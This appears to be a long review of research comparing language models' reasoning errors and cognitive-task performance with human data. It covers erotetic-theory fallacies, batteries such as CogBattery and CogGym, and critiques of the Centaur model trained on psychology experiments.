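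A score near zero before tuning may not mean that a model was rational, because a model that gives the same answer to every question also scores zero. The researchers also had to read the untuned models' choices from answer probabilities, while the tuned models wrote theirs out. Some of the increase after tuning may therefore come from better comprehension of the question, which a model needs before the question can mislead it. Lampinen and colleagues, who studied belief bias in other models, found no consistent difference between tuned and untuned ones.

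### A theory that predicts particular fallacies

All of these tests depend on errors that psychologists had already catalogued. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, instead used a theory to generate new problems and predict the human error on each. The erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means to do with questions) holds that people treat what they hear as raising a question, and treat the next piece of information as an answer to it. Consider this problem about a card game:

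- Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In the human data that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60 per cent of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't follow, because John could have a queen and another player a jack while Sally also has a king.

According to the theory, the first premise sets up two alternatives and raises the question of which is true. The reasoner then takes Sally's king as an answer, keeps whichever alternative has most in common with it, and drops the other. In simplified form:

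kept alternative = the γ with the largest |γ ∩ δ|

Here γ is one of the alternatives, written as a set of simple facts, and δ is the set of facts in the new premise. The alternative with Mary's ace shares a king with the new premise, and the one with John's queen shares nothing. The reasoner therefore keeps only the alternative with Mary's ace and concludes that she has it. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) explain in *Humans in Humans Out* that the same process produces correct reasoning when people ask enough further questions. Asking whether John might have the queen would bring back the discarded alternative. A conclusion that no further question would overturn is in "erotetic equilibrium", and the theory guarantees that such conclusions are correct.

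Richardson and colleagues used a program called PyETR, which calculates what the theory predicts. It took standard forms of argument, altered them at random, and kept combinations for which the predicted conclusion was a fallacy. After checks, 383 problems remained. The researchers turned them into stories on 12 themes, such as an alchemist studying the properties of "cosmic dust", and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. Another model translated the answers into formal notation. One program then checked whether each conclusion followed from the premises, and PyETR checked whether the theory predicted it. The main measure was:

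fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all wrong answers

They compared this fallacy rate with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. More highly rated models had higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.36. Accuracy averaged 40.6 per cent and was not correlated with the rating. *Humans in Humans Out*, an earlier study, had also found that the theory's predictions fitted larger models better, but it tested only OpenAI's GPT family.

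### How far the result goes

A correlation of 0.36 means that the models' ratings account for about 13 per cent of the variation in the ranking of their fallacy rates. With 38 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.61, and the real uncertainty is greater because many of the models are related versions from the same companies. The fallacy rates also differ in precision, because the most accurate model got 91.7 per cent of the problems right and so made only about 32 errors, while the least accurate made about 310. The result is supported by a higher correlation of 0.49 when the researchers used estimated training compute as the measure of strength, though they had estimates for only 19 models.

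The choice of problems limits the conclusion more, because PyETR selected only problems on which the theory predicted a mistake. The study therefore cannot show whether the theory also predicts which problems models get right. No people answered the 383 problems, so "human-like" here means that an answer agrees with the theory, which has support from simpler problems such as the one about Mary's ace.

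The selection may also explain why stronger models were no more accurate. On Poddar and colleagues' ordinary syllogisms, better-rated models were much more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across 12 models. Richardson and colleagues also counted any conclusion that followed from the premises as correct, even a restatement of one of them. A weak model could therefore score well by restating a premise, while a stronger model that attempted a more interesting conclusion could get it wrong.

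Reversing the premises gives a more specific test. If the premise about Sally's king comes first, the reasoner has only one possibility to consider and none to drop, so it keeps both alternatives when they come up. Reversing the order corrected between 20 and 88 per cent of fallacies, depending on the model, including 50 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68 per cent for GPT-4.5. This supports the theory, but the true effect may be smaller. Some of these answers would probably have changed on a second attempt in the original order, and the significance tests appear to leave out any new fallacies that the reversed order produced.

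### Fewer errors, but more human ones

A model's errors can become more human-like as it improves, because the fallacy rate is the share of errors that are human fallacies, and it rises when other errors fall faster. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, 15 through human fallacies and 45 by misreading the premises or losing track of them. A better model gets 25 wrong, 10 through fallacies and 15 for other reasons. The better model commits fewer fallacies, but they make up 40 per cent of its errors, compared with 25 per cent for the weak model.

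This is likely to happen when better comprehension removes careless errors faster than it removes tempting ones, since a model has to understand a problem fairly well before it can make the tempting error. Eisape and colleagues' larger PaLM 2 models fit this description. They were generally more accurate than the smaller ones, and their fallacies were closer to people's. Richardson and colleagues' models do not fit it, because the stronger ones made about as many errors as the weaker ones. The researchers also found no significant link between a model's rating and its overall rate of fallacies, so their evidence shows only that the mix of errors changed.

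The human-like share of errors does not have to keep rising as models get stronger. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, tempting errors rose from 25 to 84 per cent of all errors within the GPT-3 family, then fell to 37 per cent in ChatGPT-3.5 and to none in ChatGPT-4. The erotetic study includes few reasoning models, but its test statistic for one of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, implies that the model committed only two of the predicted fallacies in the original order. If later reasoning models are similar, the correlation between strength and human-like error may hold only for the generations the study covered.

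## Batteries of laboratory tasks

Psychologists have documented hundreds of effects, and a model that doesn't resemble people in general will still reproduce some of them. If its answers differ between two conditions at all, they have a fair chance of differing in the human direction. Researchers also choose which effects to test, and may choose ones they expect to find. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier studies had mostly tested specific behaviours in isolation. With a battery, researchers give many models the same tasks and report the failures along with the matches.

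### The first batteries

*CogBench* consists of seven experiments on learning and decision-making. It separates performance, the score a participant tries to maximise, from ten measures of how the participant does the task. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran it on 40 models. In one experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two options with unknown average payouts, and people sometimes try the option they know less about to learn more. Most of the best-known models earned more than people did but explored very little. In another experiment, participants pump up an imaginary balloon for a growing reward and lose everything if it pops. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and its chat version got the same score but showed opposite risk-taking tendencies.

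None of the seven models the paper examines most closely was human-like on most of the behavioural measures. Models trained with human ratings of their answers came closer to people overall. The paper reports that they were about twice as close on a two-dimensional map of the results, but such maps distort distances. On the original ten measures, their average distance from people was only 11.7 per cent smaller.

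*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar battery for language. The researchers preregistered 12 experiments and gave every item 1,000 times to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. ChatGPT matched the human pattern in 10 experiments and Vicuna in 7. For example, people tend to think that a made-up word like *maluma* names something round and *takete* something spiky. ChatGPT chose "round" for 79 per cent of the round-sounding words and 49 per cent of the spiky-sounding ones.

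Both models failed the same two experiments. People prefer a short form such as "math" to "mathematics" when the context makes the word predictable, but the models showed no such preference. The second experiment used sentences like "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle." People are more likely to think the rifle belongs to the poacher if the story has mentioned two poachers, because the rifle would show which one is meant, but the models' interpretations hardly changed.

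A match in this study means a statistically significant difference in the human direction, and some of the differences were very small. In one of the ten matches, ChatGPT used American words such as "apartment" 93 per cent of the time with someone who claimed to be American and 91 per cent with someone who claimed to be British. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that effects often seemed to differ substantially in strength between models and people, though they had changed some of the materials, which makes the sizes hard to compare.

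The same laboratory dealt with that problem in a later battery. Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, gave ten of the experiments to 20 models and to 1,905 people. They scored each item by comparing the distribution of human answers, P, with the distribution of the model's answers, Q:

score = 1 − ½ [KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M)]

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P/M) measures how far P is from M. The score is 1 when the model gives each answer as often as people do.

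One experiment tested whether a recently read sentence affects how people understand an ambiguous word. After reading about a man who accepted a "post" in an accountancy firm, 20 per cent of people associated "post" with jobs. When the sentence said "job" instead, 18 per cent did. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B, the most human-like Llama model in the study, were 52 and 38 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points compared with 2 for people.

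The score can hide such a mismatch because it compares answers, not the difference between conditions. With answers sorted only into job-related and other, and logarithms to base 2, the model's 52 per cent against the human 20 per cent still gives a score of about 0.92. A model that gave job-related answers 19 per cent of the time in both conditions would score almost 1 without showing any effect of the earlier sentence.

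### Matching the direction and matching the size

Models match the direction of a condition effect much more easily than its size. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced between 73 and 81 per cent of the main effects, but their effects were about two to three times as large as in people.

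The models produced a significant effect in 68 to 83 per cent of the cases where the original experiments had found none. This makes the replication rate less impressive, because a model that shows an effect for nearly every manipulation will reproduce many published findings, most of which are effects. Cui and colleagues suggest that some of the extra effects could be real but hidden by noisier human data, though they also warn of overestimation. The size of a model's effect still helps predict the size of the human one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review, reports correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between model and human effect sizes in two large collections of experiments.

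The size of an effect can be compared between people and models only if both are measured in the same unit. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares people's response times and accuracy with models' log probabilities when words are repeated, so it considers only the direction and shape of the effects. Most of the data in CogBattery are accuracy and error rates, which are in the same unit for people and models.

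### Thirteen tasks and 54 models

Hou and colleagues designed CogBattery to test whether models that show a human effect also make the errors people make. It covers 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from 23 families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models have between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. The 13 tasks cover working memory, the control of attention and responses, memory for events, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and knowledge of one's own accuracy. No single group of people has done all 13 tasks, so the human data for each task come from a separate study, in most cases with a record for every participant.

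In the n-back task, participants see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. In the 2-back version, the third letter of G, V, g is a match because it repeats the letter two steps earlier, ignoring case. Some non-matching letters are lures, which repeat a recent letter other than the one two steps earlier. The third letter of G, V, v is a lure because it repeats the letter one step earlier.

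Like people, the models wrongly accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters, so they would pass a test that checked only the direction of this difference. But they also accepted 33 per cent of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7 per cent for people. They responded "match" to true matches only 5 percentage points more often than to lures, compared with 37 points for people.

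The excess of false alarms appeared in 39 of the 54 models and in 19 of the 23 family averages. Sixteen models gave almost the same answer to every letter, but without them the excess was still 24 points. Forgetting in the usual sense can't explain the excess, because the earlier letters stayed in the prompt with numbers beside them. The models had to find the right letter and compare it, and some may have misunderstood the instructions.

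Only three models, Qwen3 4B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out their reasoning before answering, and only these three distinguished matches from lures better than people did. None of them is large, which suggests that working through the steps matters a great deal here, though three models are too few to be sure.

### Conflict between a word and a colour

In the usual Stroop task, a person sees a colour word printed in another colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour. CogBattery replaces the ink with a written colour label. Given the word "red" and the label "blue", the model should answer "blue".

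Conflict between the two lowered people's accuracy from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent, a drop of about 5 percentage points, and models' accuracy from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent, a drop of 37 points. On trials with a conflict, models answered with the word they were supposed to ignore 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. This excess over people appeared in every model family.

However, the text version changes the source of the conflict. Adults are so practised at reading that the word interferes with naming its colour, mainly by slowing the response. A model that receives both the word and the colour as text has to read both and then work out which to report. The 37 points may therefore measure how well a model follows an instruction to use one field and ignore another, which is only loosely related to suppressing a habit.

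A test with images is closer to the original. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, Patel, Wang and Fan showed models pictures of colour words in mismatched colours. GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 57 per cent in lists of 10 and 15 per cent in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on lists of 20 words but fell to 24 per cent at 40, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. People stay accurate on long lists. The failure therefore also occurs with images and in closed models. However, a model must also keep its place in a long list, and losing it would lower the score even without interference from the words.

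### Smaller and opposite gaps

The models sometimes did better than people. They repeated 75 per cent of nine-digit sequences correctly in forward order, compared with 33 per cent for people, but only 61 per cent of three-digit sequences in backward order, compared with 96 per cent for people. Both did worse when repeating digits backwards, so here too the effect had the same direction in models and people but a different size. As with the other memory tasks, the digits remained in the prompt, so the results don't measure memory capacity.

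Models were less prone than people to a well-known memory error. After studying a list of related words, people wrongly recognized 77 per cent of unseen words on the same theme, and models wrongly recognized 45 per cent. A warning about such words lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points in both people and models, one of the few effects that were about the same size in both. However, the people who received the warning and those who did not were separate groups.

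In false-belief stories, a character doesn't know that something has moved, and participants say where the character will look for it. People were right 98 per cent of the time and models 77 per cent. Between 16 and 34 of the models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the questions. A researcher who used only one presentation could therefore have reported that most models passed or that most failed.

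### Confidence and bets

Someone who is 90 per cent sure of everything may be right most of the time without having any idea which answers are the wrong ones. Type-2 AUROC measures that ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

"Type 2" means that the judgement is about the person's own answer, whereas a type-1 judgement is about the question itself. Suppose someone gives two right answers with confidence of 90 and 60 per cent, and two wrong ones with 70 and 50. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding 5 points to every rating would make the person more overconfident but leave the AUROC unchanged.

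The questions were French general-knowledge items with two options. Models were right 66 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 86 per cent, while people were right 72 per cent of the time with a confidence of 79 per cent. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people. It was lower than the human figure for 47 of the 54 models and for the average of every model family.

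Token probabilities did about as well as people's ratings. In the 41 models with readable probabilities for both options on at least half of the items, they reached 0.763, slightly better than people, while the same models' stated confidence reached 0.569. Hou and colleagues chose the half-of-items cut-off after seeing the data, and a looser one gave 0.705, so it is less certain that the models beat people than that they came close. With either cut-off, the models' probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that was mostly missing from their stated confidence.

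Betting is another way to measure confidence. Participants study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, decide whether new strings follow them too, and bet one or two sweets on each decision. People classified 65 per cent of the strings correctly and models 60 per cent. But 37 of the models placed the same bet every time, and 29 of those always bet one sweet. Gemma 3 27B always bet one sweet, even though it classified 87 per cent of the strings correctly.

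Making the same bet every time can be reasonable. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one wins, anyone who is right more than half the time should always bet high. That might justify always betting high, as eight models did, but not always betting low, as 29 did.

The researchers then repeated the task with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Of the 51 models in this test, 30 chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Only seven reliably changed letters to follow the amount. The constant bets therefore mostly reflected a preference for a label rather than confidence. The published human data don't include the share of people who always placed the same bet, so the models can't be compared with people on this measure.

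### Minimum performance and model size

A model that can't do a task at all may produce a gap that has nothing to do with the process under study. Hou and colleagues therefore set minimum-performance gates. Most required a model to beat chance on an easy part of the task, such as Stroop trials on which the word and the label agree. On a few tasks, a model had to get at least half of the easy items right. They also looked separately at the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, none of which reasoned before answering.

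The table shows some of the results, in percentage points except in the last row. The last two columns give the model average minus the human average. In the flanker task, participants give the direction of an arrow surrounded by others that may point the opposite way. In the go/no-go task, they respond to one colour and hold back for another.

| Measure | People | All models | Gap among models that passed | Gap among the nine largest |
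|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-back, ordinary letters accepted | 7.1 | 32.8 | +26.6 | +35.1 |
| Stroop, extra errors with conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | +34.8 | +4.3 |
| Flanker, extra errors with conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 | +31.9 | +10.0 |
| Go/no-go, false alarms | 21.4 | 25.4 | −4.9 | −21.4 |
| False-belief stories, accuracy | 98.3 | 77.2 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Stated confidence, type-2 AUROC | 0.714 | 0.573 | −0.108 | −0.026 |

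Counting only the models that passed the gate made little difference to the gaps on n-back and Stroop, but it widened the gap on the flanker task from about 7 points to 32. The flanker gap over all 54 models was too small to be reliable, probably because some models were guessing. A model that guesses makes as many errors without conflict as with it, so including it shrinks the average gap.

The gates are easy to pass, however. Of the 32 models that passed on n-back, 19 had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on matches and accuracy on non-matches) below 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A model can pass the Stroop gate by reading the word, which is the mistake the other trials are meant to reveal. The gates exclude some models that are only guessing, but a pass doesn't show that a model understood the task.

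Larger models came much closer to people on Stroop interference and stated confidence. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.12 in AUROC, nearly the full gap to the human figure. False alarms on n-back did not decline with size, and seven of the nine largest models made more than people do. The estimates are rough because there are only nine models: the interval for the n-back gap runs from about 10 to 64 points, and the Stroop interval from −3 to 14.

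A model can also become less like people as its scores improve. None of the nine largest models made a false alarm on the go/no-go task, where people respond wrongly on about a fifth of the trials. This is one reason why larger models were not consistently closer to the human average, measured in human standard deviations. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70 per cent of the models were over one standard deviation from that average.

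### Do the tasks measure the abilities they are named after?

Psychologists group these tasks by the ability they are supposed to measure. If the groups applied to models, a model's results on digit span and operation span (remembering letters while checking sums) should help predict its n-back result, because all three are working-memory tasks.

In their test, Hou and colleagues left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task. The baseline prediction used the first principal component of the other 12 tasks, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. This component is much like a general measure of strength. It accounted for 39 per cent of the variation between models and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

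Adding the scores from the same group of tasks reduced the prediction error by 3 per cent, with an interval from −6 to 6. The researchers then tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15 per cent did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping. Grouping the tasks by answer format didn't reliably reduce the error either.

A negative result like this could mean that the test was too weak. To check, the researchers simulated 100 sets of scores in which tasks from the same group were related about as strongly as they are in people. In 97 of the sets, no more than 5 per cent of the arbitrary groupings matched the real one, so the models' 15 per cent would be unusual if their abilities were organized as strongly as people's. But the researchers based the strength of those relationships on only five tasks, and a direct comparison of models with the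 345 people who had done those five was inconclusive. It is safest to treat a model's "working memory score" as an average over three tasks, with no evidence yet that it predicts performance on a fourth.

### What CogBattery left out

The people in the source studies saw letters appear and disappear, pressed keys against a deadline and named real colours. No people took the text versions of these tasks. This difference matters least for the general-knowledge questions and belief stories, where people had read the same items, and most for Stroop and the memory tasks.

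Of the 54 models, 51 answered without reasoning, and the three that reasoned did far better on n-back, so the false alarms may be typical only of models that have to answer at once. The researchers tested no closed models and didn't check whether any model had seen the published items in training. They took one answer per item with random sampling turned off, so a model's variability can't be compared with people's. They also chose the main measure for each task after seeing initial results. Choosing selectively could exaggerate the gaps, but across all measures, 95 of the 104 differences that first looked reliable remained so after the researchers allowed for sampling error in the human data.

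*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger battery of 258 experiments from 100 papers. The experiments were converted into a common format, from which a program generates both the human task and the model's prompt. The paper tests 50 models, including closed ones. Most of the experiments concern everyday judgements, such as who is to blame for an accident, and many have no right answer.

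A new group of 521 participants did the converted versions of 15 of the experiments. Their average answers predicted the original participants' averages with an R² (the squared correlation) of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the conversion can't account for most of the model's shortfall. Across all the text experiments, the best model reached 0.59, compared with a human reliability of 0.93.

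To check whether test items had leaked into the training data, Wu and colleagues asked models to name the paper each experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments, but its recall of titles had no significant relation to how well it matched the human data. A model may have learned from a paper without being able to name it, so the check is less reassuring about exposure than about recognition. The results also varied widely within topics such as moral judgement or physical reasoning, and even between experiments in the same paper, which fits CogBattery's finding that the usual labels predict little.

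The two batteries disagree about size. In *CogGym*, larger open-weight models matched people better, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and fit on text. Part of the reason may be that R² ignores the scale of an effect, and a model that doubled every human difference could still score 1. But larger models also did better on a second measure, which compares whole distributions of answers and would penalize such exaggeration. (For this measure, the models wrote out a distribution themselves, because their repeated answers hardly varied.)

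The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. In the 11 *CogGym* experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The model resembled people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. A stronger model can still get closer to human performance on such tasks, whereas the largest models in CogBattery had already outperformed people on go/no-go.

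## A model trained on human choices

The models in these batteries learned to predict text or to be helpful, so any resemblance to laboratory participants was a by-product. Centaur is a language model trained on the participants' choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025) as a step towards a single theory of human thinking.

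### How Centaur was made

For the training data, called Psych-101, the researchers wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each record covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, the text describes two slot machines that pay out points, then lists each choice and its result, such as pressing C and losing 8 points or pressing B and getting nothing. The researchers picked experiments that would lose little when turned into text, and most of them concern learning and decision-making.

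They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They left its parameters unchanged and added small trainable matrices beside them, so that a step in the network that used to compute XW now computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the input to the step, W holds the original parameters, L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices, and α sets how much the new matrices contribute. They add 0.15 per cent to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on one processor. It corrected the model only for its predictions of the key presses, not the rest of the text.

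The researchers held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and scored the probability that Centaur assigned to each of their choices, given everything in the session up to that point. The average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for a collection of specialised cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the choices people actually made. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

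The specialised models were at a disadvantage, however. Psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could adjust to a person by reading their earlier choices. In two experiments for which Binz and colleagues could estimate a noise ceiling, Centaur exceeded it, because the standard estimate ignores patterns in a person's sequence of choices. When Centaur had to predict each choice in isolation, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half the ceiling.

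### Moving away from the training data

A good fit to new participants in familiar experiments is weak evidence about how Centaur works, because training optimized for that fit. The GPT-2 models that Yoshida and colleagues retrained on garden-path slowdowns had the same problem. Better evidence has to come from tasks unlike those in the training data.

Binz and colleagues tried three such tasks, each further from Psych-101 than the last. The first was the two-step task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. In the usual version, participants choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to the other. They then choose one of two aliens on that planet, who may give them treasure. The second task was a repeated choice among three options with unknown payouts, like the slot machines. Psych-101 had tasks of this kind with two options and with more than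 three, but none with exactly three. The third task used logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test, and Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning. The last column of the table gives the score for guessing evenly.

| Task | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61 with five answers |

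*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* uses a measure that makes these figures easier to compare:

share of information captured = (ln k − NLL) / ln k

Here k is the number of options and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. Centaur captures 26 per cent of the available information with the magic carpets and 62 per cent with three options. The logic result is much weaker. Questions in the admission test have five possible answers, and if the experiment kept all five, Centaur's predictions were slightly worse than guessing. Training on human choices had improved Llama's predictions but had not produced a useful model of how people reason about these questions.

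Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did on six other new tasks, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although the difference on one of them was not significant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur more broadly using Psych-201, a new dataset with 3.5 times as many participants. On the Psych-201 tasks that Centaur was not trained on, its predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. So some of what it learned carries over to new tasks, but the gain is modest.

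### Response times and brain scans

Centaur's training data did not include response times, but its answer probabilities helped to predict them. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are less certain which option to choose. Binz and colleagues therefore used the entropy of Centaur's answer probabilities to predict nearly 4 million response times. The regression accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent using entropy from Llama and 77 per cent using entropy from the specialised models. The regression's grouping terms, which capture differences such as some people being slower in general, contribute to all three figures, so the gap between models matters more than the 87 per cent.

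The researchers also tried to predict brain activity from the vectors inside Centaur. For 94 people who had done the two-step task in a scanner, Centaur's vectors gave better predictions than Llama's. The predictions were best for the left motor cortex, but participants pressed keys with their right hands, so Centaur may have done well just because it was good at predicting the key presses. In a second dataset, five people read 1,000 short sentences. The correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama, a difference that was barely significant overall and not significant at any single layer.

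### Removing the instructions

When the paper came out, Binz said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*). Several groups have since tried to validate it.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text Centaur received in the four tasks on which it had done best. In one condition they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to answer J every time. In the third they deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed. They argued that if Centaur understood the tasks, its fit should drop to chance without the instructions, and it should always choose J when told to.

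When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the key presses, it did better on two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial regularities in the data, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

The test with the misleading instruction is weaker than it looks, because the rest of the text still showed a person pressing both keys. A system trained to predict people should infer that this person was not following the instruction. The condition with only key presses is more troubling for Centaur's makers, since it removes everything a participant would have been thinking about. It also casts doubt on whether the specialised models are strong competitors, because they had the task information and still lost twice. But Centaur predicted people significantly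 better with the full text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was not relying on key presses alone.

Centaur's makers did not respond to questions about the study before Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* was published. Several of them, including Binz and Eric Schulz, the senior author of the Nature paper, addressed the general problem in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026). They accept that such models may use shortcuts and fail on truly new tasks, and say it is still debated whether Centaur can generalize to entirely new kinds of experiment. They recommend using these models to generate hypotheses and not "as ground truth".

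### Predicting a choice and making one

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that predicts a person's choices well, one at a time, can still behave nothing like a person. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often for 50 rounds and the other for the next 50. A participant notices the change after a few rounds and switches once. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once in 99 predictions, but it will never switch when it plays the game itself.

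When Centaur did this task with its own choices fed back into the prompt, it adapted to the change less than the ordinary Llama did, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not from people, so the result is clearer evidence of a failure to adapt than of a departure from human behaviour.

The other two tasks did use human data. In the horizon task, participants get either one or six free choices between two slot machines. With six, people try the less familiar machine more often, since they have time to use what they learn. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own choices did not show this effect. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, participants must discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur kept applying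 the old rule, or lost track of the right one, much more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself. They reported that it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. The two groups measured different things. Average earnings can match even if the model behaves the same with one free choice as with six, and the task was designed to measure how behavior differs between those two conditions.

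Another objection is that Centaur lacks human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports "wildly implausible" behaviour under simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. It also argues that Centaur was never severely tested for the effects that matter to psychological theory. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, so Centaur could learn roughly when people start to forget. But it would not share that limit, because the whole sequence would still be in its context. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because the same method would fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not they came from people.

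### The ascription fallacy and the Minimal Cognitive Grid

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) present a method for testing claims that an AI system thinks like a human. They accuse Centaur's makers of an "ascription fallacy", that is, inferring from human-level behaviour that a system works as people do, and then explaining its behaviour with theories of the human mind. In Pylyshyn's terms, this treats weak equivalence as if it were strong. The mistake is more tempting with Centaur because it was trained to match human behaviour. Binz and colleagues were more careful than the accusation suggests, since they say the model has yet to be turned into a theory, but they do call it a model of human cognition.

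Da Pelo and colleagues use the Minimal Cognitive Grid rather than judging a system by its behaviour alone. The grid scores a system on three dimensions. Structure is whether the system contains the mechanisms that psychologists think people use, generality is the range of abilities it covers, and performance match is how close its accuracy, errors and response times are to people's. They applied the grid to Centaur on the two-step task.

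| Dimension | Centaur's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Generality | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Performance match | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.42 | |

For structure, Da Pelo and colleagues listed four requirements: learning step by step from feedback, planning with knowledge of where each spaceship tends to go, keeping information in memory, and having a limited memory. Centaur met only the third. They based these judgements on the network's design and did not search its vectors for signs of learning or planning. They gave it zero for learning because its parameters stay fixed during the task, but a Transformer can also change its behaviour as its context grows. Counting that as learning would raise the overall score from 0.42 to about 0.59. When they tested the score's stability by changing its weights by 30 per cent, it only moved between 0.32 and 0.51.

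The three parts of performance match have problems of their own. The accuracy score is

A = 1 / (1 + |Δ|)

where Δ is the difference between the model's result and a human baseline. The two-step task has no right answers, so Da Pelo and colleagues used a specialised model's negative log-likelihood of 0.58 as the baseline. Centaur's 0.51 gives a score of 0.93. But a coin toss, at 0.69, would get about 0.90, and Centaur loses points for predicting people better than the baseline does.

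The response-time score for a task compares the model's average time, t_m, with the human average, t_h:

T = 1 / (1 + |t_m − t_h| / t_h)

Da Pelo and colleagues left this blank for Centaur because its speed depends on the hardware. They also rejected the evidence from Hick's law, arguing that entropy only restates the choice probabilities that Centaur had learned to match. Entropy does restate those probabilities, but people's response times were not in the training data, so the prediction about them could have failed. The formula would also miss most of what response times can show, because a program that paused for the average human response time on every item would score a perfect 1, even though no item slowed it down more than another.

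For errors, each task gets +1 if the system reproduces the human pattern and −1 if it does not. The average, Ē, is then converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

E = (Ē + 1) / 2

In the two-step task, the "error" is a failure to plan. Suppose a spaceship takes a participant to a planet it rarely visits, and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who plans will next take the other spaceship, which goes to that planet more often, while someone who repeats what worked will take the same one again. People vary in how much they plan, with one cluster of planners and another of repeaters, and Centaur's simulated choices had a similar spread. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore gave Centaur +1, and a score of 1.

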